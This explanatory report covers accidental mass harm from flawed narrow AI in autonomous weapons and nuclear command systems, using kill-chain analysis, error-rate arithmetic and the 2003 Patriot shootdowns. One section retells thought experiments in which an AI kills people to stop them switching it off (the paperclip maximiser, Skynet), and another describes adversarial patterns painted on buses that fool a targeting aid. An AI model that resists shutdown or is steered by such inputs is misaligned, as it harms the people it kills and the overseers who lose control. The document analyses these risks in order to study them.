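# Accidental harm from flawed narrow AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear command systems

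## Narrow AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command systems

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide weapons, plan operations and sort sensor data. Most of this software is narrow AI, meaning that each program does a limited range of tasks, such as picking out vehicles in drone video or predicting where a missile will land. General-purpose language models, the software behind chatbots, can do many more tasks, but they count as narrow AI here when a military gives them a single job, such as summarising intelligence reports. None of these systems is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task. American officials who use that word may mean ordinary software, however, because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s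 updated AI policy*.

This section covers unintended mass harm involving narrow AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear command systems, from a single strike that kills scores of people to a nuclear exchange. As an example of the scale at the lower end, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report of June 2026. The death toll alone does not establish what went wrong or whether software played any part.

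### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition therefore depends on whether the weapon or a person selects the target. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous in this sense, so the capability is older than today's AI. A more recent example is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and crashes into what it finds) that Russia deployed in February 2025. It reportedly uses AI to perceive, choose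 and attack targets where jamming has cut the radio link, though the label "autonomous" comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source.

The directive calls weapons semi-autonomous if they attack only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Software in these weapons may still detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, choose when to fire and steer the weapon on its final approach. Many of the errors that could kill the wrong people can therefore occur in weapons that are not classed as autonomous.

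The boundary of the category is also unclear. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, for instance, but a whole model of tank is too broad. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves open whether a swarm that then hunts them one by one is still attacking what the operator selected. The directive may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early October.

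A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions but does not fire weapons itself. A person formally decides what to do. A clear example is the Maven Smart System, which all US combatant commands use for intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each. The user can select a box, see which aircraft or missiles are near enough to hit the target, and compare them by measures such as time to strike.

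*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, divides the work of such systems into three functions. Descriptive software arranges data into a picture of the situation, predictive software estimates what will happen next, and prescriptive software proposes what to do. Maven's yellow boxes are descriptive, while a ranked list of strike options would be prescriptive. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that descriptive software can also be dangerous, because the layout of a screen or the wording of a summary can lead a commander towards an escalatory conclusion that the software never recommended.

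### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to checking the result of the strike. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* lists the six steps in US doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Five slightly different steps make it easier to follow an error from its source to its victims: find, identify, decide, strike and assess.

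Finding means turning video, intercepted signals and databases into a list of possible targets. Identifying means establishing what each one is, exactly where it is, and whether it is still there. In the decision step, a commander judges whether the attack is lawful and worthwhile and picks a weapon. The strike follows, and a guidance system often steers the weapon on its own for the last stretch. Assessment means determining what the weapon hit and whether to fire again.

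Software is already used at each of these steps. Defense One (2026) describes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, as part of the larger Maven system. It also cites a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping US forces in the war with Iran to gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess damage. These reports show that the tools were in use, but not how much weight anyone gave to their output in a particular strike.

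The order of the steps matters because an error in one step affects those that follow. If an image classifier labels a bus as a missile launcher, the system may then track it perfectly, choose a sensible weapon and guide the missile to within a metre, but it will still hit a bus. If the assessment software relies on the same label, it will record a destroyed launcher, and nobody will learn of the mistake.

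### In, on and out of the loop

The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in a system's operation. With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until that person approves. A person on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. A person out of the loop neither approves nor stops the system's actions once it is running. Just Security roughly matches the first arrangement to semi-autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's directive and the second to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which can fire without permission but can be overridden by a person.

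Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on its operator's orders as well as its engineering. The American company Anduril builds a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on each attack, which puts the person in the loop. A change of orders could turn the same drone from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one overnight. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind a weapon is. A 2021 UN report described the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this.

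The phrases are also vague unless they specify a function, because a system can be autonomous in one function only. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate without a further command. People were therefore in the loop for target selection but not for the last part of the flight. With Maven, nearly the reverse is true. A person approves the strike, but the search for candidate targets may have run without human supervision, and the person choosing from the resulting list doesn't see what the system left out.

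This complicates the line that US commanders draw, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. NDTV's Bloomberg report says the Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised principles describe future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in place of systems in which a person initiates them, which would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the revised principles, because the official was describing current systems. There is a separate dispute about what people would need to know and be able to do for their control to be meaningful.

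### The nuclear chain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to control its nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the American system through an imagined Russian first strike.

Infrared satellites will probably give the first sign of a missile launch, and ground radars should then pick up the missiles in flight. An attack warning requires evidence from independent kinds of sensor, so that one faulty instrument cannot trigger it alone. Even at this first stage, algorithms have to combine the data and separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals planted by hackers.

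Officials then assess the warning in a series of scripted conference calls, starting with the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow firmer, the president, the secretary of defense and senior commanders join a missile attack conference over secure lines to confirm the details and review the options for a response. The advice to the president consists largely of attack plans that staff prepared long before, along with some that planners adapt to the crisis.

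Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he proves his identity with codes from a card kept on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre turns his order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Missile crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to launch. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authorised code. Once an intercontinental missile has left its silo, nobody can disable it.

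All of this has to happen within 15 to 30 minutes if the attack comes from another continent, and within a few minutes if the missiles come from a nearby submarine. This time pressure is why AI attracts planners and alarms their critics. Hays suggests that better software could make warnings clearer and so leave more time for more people to confer. He also sees possible uses in adapting attack plans, authenticating orders and estimating damage after a strike. But the designers of the permissive action links meant them to slow the process down so that people could check it, and software built for speed could gradually remove that delay. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and would keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential order. Nuclear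 states are known to use AI for far fewer tasks, mainly related to early warning.

Nuclear launch procedures differ from country to country. According to SIPRI's paper, a single leader decides in France, Russia and the United States, while China may require the consent of a collective body. The paper also describes Russia and the United States as ready to launch within minutes of a warning of attack. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover that a warning is false. Hays is more cautious about the United States, noting that it deliberately does not disclose whether it would launch on warning or wait for the first detonations.

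Chernavskikh and Palayer name three places where AI could add to nuclear danger: NC3, the vehicles that carry warheads (such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously), and conventional forces. They concentrate on the last because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that may carry either kind of warhead. Because of this entanglement, a targeting error in a conventional war could destroy something that the other side needs for nuclear retaliation.

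### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

SIPRI defines nuclear escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict past what one or more parties see as a critical threshold, until someone uses nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer follow the usual division of escalation into three kinds. Deliberate escalation is intended by a state, as when a government that is losing a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that the act will cross a rival's threshold. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, unaware that the rival also relies on that radar to detect nuclear attack. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised action, such as a technical malfunction or a crew firing without orders.

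Machine error most obviously belongs to the accidental kind, but it can also contribute to the other two. A decision-support system that fails to recognize a radar's nuclear role can lead to inadvertent escalation, even if every later step goes as the commander intended. The hardest case to classify is a leader who intentionally launches because a warning system has reported missiles that do not exist. It makes more sense to class this launch as an accident, because the leader would not have ordered it with accurate information.

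### Accident, misuse and sabotage

Intent distinguishes accidents from other ways military AI can kill. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something wrong, as when a government uses accurate targeting software to massacre civilians. Better accuracy would make the massacre worse. In sabotage, an enemy causes the harm on purpose, for example by corrupting the data used to train a targeting model.

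The Pentagon's directive uses the term "failure" to cover coding errors, human mistakes and unforeseen situations, but also enemy jamming, decoys and cyberattack. This is reasonable for an engineer, since a weapon has to work against an opponent who is trying to break it. However, a count of failures in this sense would be larger than a count of accidents. Hostile action can still lead to an accident. If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator and the drone then attacks an ambulance, the deaths are accidental, because the enemy wanted to stop the drone and neither side wanted the ambulance hit.

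The law of war allows some attacks that are expected to kill civilians, but forbids those in which the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The directive therefore counts civilian deaths as an "unintended engagement" only where they go beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander expects an attack to kill five bystanders, judges it lawful and proceeds, those deaths are not accidental, whether or not the decision was right. But if the estimate of five came from software that missed fifty people in the basement, and they were killed too, most of the deaths were unintended.

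The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Commanders who field a weapon that meets this standard therefore know that it may hit the wrong people, much as an airline knows that one of its aircraft may crash. Those deaths would still be accidental, because nobody chose the victims.

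## Why mass casualties do not require superintelligence

Software can kill many people without being intelligent if it controls something dangerous enough. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software used no machine learning. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) blame the haste with which Boeing developed and tested the aircraft to compete with Airbus. An accident with a weapon could take a similar course. The argument that it could kill on a large scale rests on four premises.

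### The argument in four premises

The destructive power comes from the weapon, so a warhead does the same damage whether a general's judgement or a misread sensor led to its launch. Armed forces already have these weapons, so software does not have to invent, build or steal them.

Software also needs authority over the weapon, as in an autonomous weapon, or influence over the people who hold that authority, as in a decision-support system. This influence can be very indirect. In Arnold and Toner's hypothetical scenario, an American missile defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. The American software controls only defensive missiles, but it influences foreign commanders who never see its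 output.

Software already has some influence in real nuclear forces. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes early-warning systems that rely heavily on automation to alert their operators. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces uses AI to organise and analyse incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command. The danger depends on what the software does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, who thought AI might be less risky in weapons research but could present extreme risks when used to support decisions.

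An accident also requires an error, and software of any size contains some. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry. Machine learning adds failures that do not come from a faulty line of code, and Arnold and Toner describe three kinds. In a failure of robustness, unfamiliar or corrupted input makes a system malfunction, as the glare did. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. Their invented examples include a power company's program that runs the turbines for maximum profit during a heatwave until dozens of them break, because its algorithm takes no account of wear. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

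Finally, the checks on the software must have too little time or independence to stop the error. Maas points out that a person on the loop may be unable to step in if the system acts fast enough. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, insurgents paint patterns on school buses that make an American targeting aid classify them as enemy vehicles. Analysts on high alert order strikes on several buses, and 140 children die. The deception makes this sabotage rather than an accident, but an innocent pattern that confused the software would have given the hurried analysts the same alert.

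More time does not help much if the reviewer has only the software's own output to go on. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient in nuclear command, because new technologies can make the information that person receives unreliable.

If all four premises hold, many people can die even if the software has no hostile goal, makes no plans and lacks general intelligence. The premise about checks is the easiest to dispute because it is false for some systems. Maas gives the example of algorithms that advise on criminal sentences. Human institutions carry out those decisions slowly enough for people to notice mistakes, and a human in the loop can be a fairly effective safeguard. A military that took a day over each target and consulted a separate source of intelligence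 might also catch most errors, so the argument applies to forces that do not work this way.

### Accounts in which an AI outwits people

The best-known accounts of AI catastrophe involve superintelligence rather than flawed narrow AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The thought experiment relies on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals give an AI reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and its own survival. The paperclip maker therefore kills people, without malice, to stop them switching it off.

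The superintelligence scenario depends on the AI's ability to defeat human resistance. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) attributes to Bostrom the view that a superintelligence could outsmart any containment. Anyone who defends such an account has to explain how the AI would gain that ability and why it would use it against people. A weapons accident needs no such explanation, because people have already connected the software to the weapon and want it to work.

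A computer would not need self-awareness to launch nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes one that could launch them without further human action once someone had turned it on. It contrasts this far simpler machine with Skynet, the fictional AI often associated with nuclear weapons, which becomes self-aware and launches nuclear attacks to stop people shutting it down. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that preventing a Skynet does little to reduce the real risk of unintended launches, because errors can spread undetected through a complex system even when people make the final decision.

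Flawed narrow AI and superintelligence need different safeguards. Research on giving a superintelligence the right goals would not stop a classifier from mistaking glare for missiles. Better training might, but it would not protect against a superintelligence.

### Counting wrongful strikes

A simple formula shows how the size of an operation, the quality of the software and the quality of human review combine:

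expected wrongful strikes = decisions × error rate × share of errors that review misses

"Expected" means the average over many similar operations. A decision here is one proposed target, and an error is a proposal to attack something that the force should not attack. In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 targets and gets 10 of them (1%) wrong. If review catches 90% of the errors, one wrongful strike goes ahead. If review catches only 30%, seven go ahead. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone does not determine the number of wrongful strikes.

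The three quantities also affect one another. If the same staff review ten times as many targets, each target gets a tenth of the time, and they will probably miss a larger share of the errors. A blurred image that the software misidentifies may also mislead the analyst, so tests with obvious mistakes would overestimate the share of errors that analysts catch.

Saltini and Pan propose a similar calculation for nuclear command, borrowed from the safety analysis of nuclear power plants. In their example, an AI hallucinates threat data, producing false information that looks plausible. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may catch the error by checking the original readings from the early-warning system. If that also fails, the false data become the basis for strike recommendations. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives the risk from that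 one starting event.

The risk depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that false threat data appear once a year, and that the automatic check and the operators each miss one case in 1,000. If they fail independently, false data get past both about once in a million years. If the operators rely on the same corrupted feed and miss whatever the automatic check misses, it happens about once in a thousand years. Saltini and Pan suggest 1 in 10 million per year as a possible ceiling for the risk of accidental launch. They also concede that it may be impossible to estimate these probabilities confidently, in which case trying would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

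### One flaw in a thousand units

An average error rate can also hide the risk of many weapons failing at once. If 1,000 drones each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target during an operation, and their errors are independent, about 10 will fail. The number will nearly always be between 2 and 20, and the chance that all 1,000 fail together is negligible.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 drones run identical software with one shared flaw, and that there is a 1% chance that conditions during an operation will trigger it in all of them. The average is still 10 failures per operation, but with this common-mode error, all 1,000 drones attack the wrong targets in one operation out of 100 and none fail in the rest. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is about 3 drones when failures are independent and nearly 100 with the shared flaw.

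A good record is also weaker evidence of safety when the flaw is shared. Independent errors would almost certainly show up in the first operation, but with the shared flaw there is a 60% chance that 50 operations in a row will pass without a failure. By then, commanders may have come to trust the fleet and relaxed their checks. Maas fears something similar for AI in general, because it is often unclear what a near miss would look like in an opaque system, so its operators may get few warnings.

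Arnold and Toner include "systems with many instances" among the conditions that make severe accidents more likely. They imagine a company that updates all its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face close to the windshield. City buses then start carrying advertisements that show Bruce Springsteen's face, and the taxis brake for it, causing thousands of collisions. A military would also have reasons to run the same software on every drone, since it is cheaper to maintain and any improvement can go to the whole fleet. But the drones would then share the same flaws. If two drones run the same model on similar images, one confirming the other's identification is not an independent check.

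### How far the literature supports the claim

The work closest to the argument about weapons accidents is by Arnold and Toner and by Maas. Arnold and Toner's scenarios are invented, though most draw on real incidents, so they show how an accident could happen but not how often to expect one. Maas applies the theory of normal accidents, which holds that complex and tightly linked systems are bound to fail now and then. He cites real cases, such as the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Few people died in those cases, so they are better evidence for the premises about error and weak checks than for any forecast of mass casualties.

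In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the broader argument that existing kinds of AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. They argue that an AI arms race could lead to nuclear war by souring relations between nuclear states until one is more likely to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy a rival's nuclear forces or command centres quickly enough to make a preventive attack tempting. Both scenarios could occur even if the software worked perfectly, so they are reasons to worry about military AI but not evidence about accidents.

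Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of AI catastrophe. "Decisive" ones are sudden, and she associates them with superintelligence. In "accumulative" ones, many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. An accidental nuclear war would be sudden but could start with ordinary software, so it would not fit neatly into either group. Her account of error cascades fits it better, because a mistake can grow as programs build on one another's flawed output, much as a wrong label passes down the kill chain.

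Sceptics of AI catastrophe mostly have superintelligence in mind. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) objects that current generative models are narrow and lack the properties that would make catastrophic scenarios plausible. He disputes the argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to a superintelligence with lethal goals, but even if he is right, targeting systems are no safer.

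*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, records a more relevant reply. One speaker argues that narrow systems avoid existential risk because they are verifiable and controllable, with defined edge cases. This may be true of a program with a small set of possible inputs, but there is no clear limit to what a camera might see over a battlefield. Arnold and Toner argue that modern machine learning systems cannot be verified in this way, because they have far too many possible situations to test, and checking a sample gives little confidence about extreme cases.

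### Could AI make fewer errors than people?

People also bomb the wrong buildings, and they get tired, frightened and angry. If software makes fewer mistakes, a military that refuses to use it will kill more civilians by accident. Technology might also improve nuclear warning. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and list improved confidence in warnings among the opportunities from new technology. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that AI could improve the processing of surveillance data, but they also saw a risk of accidental error if it combined data from early-warning sites. Both reports record expert opinion, not measured error rates.

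This objection succeeds only if using AI lowers the number of wrongful strikes, and a lower error rate may not be enough to do that. Suppose that human analysts propose 100 targets, get 5% wrong and have half their errors caught in review. They cause 2.5 wrongful strikes on average. The software in the earlier example is wrong only 1% of the time, but with 1,000 targets it makes ten errors on average, and weak review misses seven of them. The software still does better per target, and would cause only 0.7 wrongful strikes on average if commanders used it for the same 100 targets. Whether AI reduces harm therefore depends partly on whether commanders use it to choose the same number of targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

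A comparison of software with human analysts also has to cover real conditions and rare disasters. Software that beats analysts on clear images may do worse in smoke or against decoys. Analysts with the same training or the same bad intelligence can share a mistake too, but they are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way at the same moment. Good software may also lead people to check its output less carefully. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a ship's vision system is so effective that captains sometimes stop posting a lookout. One night, when no lookout is posted, the system misses floating debris.

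If the objection succeeded, it would be a strong reason to use AI in targeting, but it would not refute the four premises. They concern whether narrow AI can cause mass casualties, not whether people would cause more.

### Does only nuclear use matter?

Another objection is that a targeting or warning error could cause a global catastrophe only if it involved nuclear weapons. If all 1,000 drones in the example attacked the wrong targets and each killed 20 people, 20,000 people would die. This would be atrocious, but most of the world would carry on.

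This seems right as a point about direct effects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the possibility of nuclear winter, in which a nuclear war's effects on the climate cause widespread famine and perhaps human extinction. No conventional strike has consequences like these. But even a nuclear war might leave survivors who could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and some might adapt after even an unprecedented disaster. Kasirzadeh answers a related objection by citing COVID-19 as an example of how connected the modern world is. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread everywhere, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

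The objection justifies ignoring conventional systems only if conventional errors would not lead to nuclear use and faulty software would not affect nuclear decisions. The first condition is doubtful where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. For the second, the American requirement for evidence from independent kinds of sensor offers some protection, but a program that merged the readings before anyone saw them separately could undermine it.

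Those who predict a nuclear catastrophe also need to show how a particular error would get past the other sensors, the officers on the conference calls and finally the president, and how likely each step is. Mass casualties require much less, since a single wrongful strike on a crowded building can kill more than a hundred people.

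## How autonomous weapons pick the wrong target

Before an autonomous weapon attacks an object, its software has to identify it, a step engineers call automatic target recognition. In weapons that use machine learning, the software usually turns sensor data into features, features into a score for each kind of object, and the scores into a decision to attack or hold fire.

### From sensor data to attack

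A camera supplies at least one number for each pixel, a thermal camera records heat, and a radar records echoes. A truck several kilometres away may fill only a few dozen pixels, and dust, rain or a scratched lens can hide the details that distinguish it from a rocket launcher. Later calculations cannot reliably restore those details. An enemy can also fool the sensors, for example by putting a heater inside an inflatable tank so that it looks real to a thermal camera.

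The software then computes features, patterns that help to tell objects apart, such as the outline of a gun barrel. In older systems engineers choose the features by hand. A machine-learning model derives them from thousands of labelled pictures, and its designers often can't say exactly which ones it relies on. If most launchers in those pictures stood on sand and most lorries on tarmac, the model may learn to tell them apart by the ground. It will then do well on test pictures from the same collection but mistake a lorry on a beach for a launcher. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. Snow or a new type of camera can also cause such errors.

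Gaps in the training images also cause errors. A model trained on few images of tractors may be unable to reliably classify one towing a long irrigation pipe. More images would help with tractors, but not with every civilian look-alike. A farmer and a militia may drive the same model of pickup, and overhead images cannot show whose it is.

Next, the model gives each class of object a raw score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, usually with the softmax function:

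share of a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose a model knows only tanks, lorries and cars, and it gives a tractor raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for those classes. Softmax converts the scores to 94% for "tank" and divides the other 6% between lorry and car. The 94% means only that the picture fits "tank" much better than the two alternatives, not that 94 out of 100 such objects are tanks. The three percentages must also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Designers can add a class for everything else, but it will work best on objects that resemble the examples they thought to include.

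The weapon attacks if the score for a target class exceeds a set threshold. It must then keep tracking the same object as the object's image grows and shakes. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. If a bus had been there, the drone would have wrongly hit it despite having correctly identified the armoured vehicle.

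### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold for classifying an object as a target lets the weapon attack more real targets, but also more objects that only look like them. Raising the threshold prevents some wrongful attacks but causes the weapon to miss more real targets. Better software can reduce both errors at once, but with any given software, the designer has to trade one against the other.

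The best probability threshold for attacking depends on how bad each error is. If a wrongful attack is W times as bad as a missed target, and p is the probability that the object is a real target, the expected harm is (1 − p) × W from attacking and p from holding fire. Attacking therefore does less expected harm only when p is greater than W ÷ (W + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 99% if a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad.

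W is a moral and military judgement that engineers cannot measure, and it changes with the situation. A crew defending a base against ballistic missiles has reason to accept a lower threshold than a drone crew hunting trucks, because a missed target can kill hundreds of people on the crew's own side. The formula also works only if p is accurate, and the 94% given for the tractor was not.

### When most vehicles are civilian

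Even when target-recognition software is accurate, most of its alerts can be wrong if real targets are rare. In a hypothetical region with 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. The software detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It raises 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts are for civilian vehicles.

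A higher threshold would help. The table compares this setting with two stricter ones, again with invented numbers.

| Military vehicles detected | Civilian vehicles flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 80 | about 50 | 38% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 60 | about 10 | 14% |

On the strictest setting, the weapon fails to detect 40 of the 100 military vehicles, and one alert in seven is still wrong. A commander under pressure to find launchers might well reject a setting that overlooks so many vehicles.

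Laboratory tests can hide the problem. If half the vehicles in a test are military, the first setting produces 4,750 correct alerts and 100 false ones for every 10,000 vehicles, so only 2% of alerts are wrong. Scores can be misleading for the same reason. If a model is trained on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, a score of 95% may correctly represent odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle is military. Where civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 99 to 1, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%.

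Commanders can reduce the share of wrong alerts without changing the software by using the weapon only where civilians are scarce, such as over open sea or an evacuated front line. But the ratio of military targets to civilians can change during a battle. If tanks hide and refugees take to the road, a larger share of alerts will be wrong even though the recogniser works as before.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

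During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The system used fixed rules, not machine learning. Engineers had specified what a hostile missile looks like on radar, and the computer compared each object's recorded path with those criteria. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. It also used identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

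Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator directs each step ("in the loop"), or in automatic mode, where the operator only supervises ("on the loop"). Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among far more ambiguous objects. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual situations. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step.

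The first aircraft shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent fitted them. Rules based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower.

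The next safeguard, identification friend or foe (IFF), failed. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, Mode 4, probably because its IFF had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

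The operators had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal, were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired in what they took to be self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator. The British board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody died (Ding, 2024).

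On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts differ on how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In that version, each unit's report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

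In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the Tornado's loss, units had put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before firing. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. Hawley took part in the Army's later review and explains the mechanism in more detail than Central Command's summary does, but the summary is the official finding, and the two accounts contradict each other about the order to fire.

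Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Ding gets 25% by counting three incidents among 12 engagements, but one of the three involved the F-16, at which Patriot never fired. The 18% figure is therefore the better measure of wrongful attacks.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up nearly one in five of its engagements. This is the base-rate problem again, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. The board also pointed out that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even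 very rare failures could be expected to kill someone.

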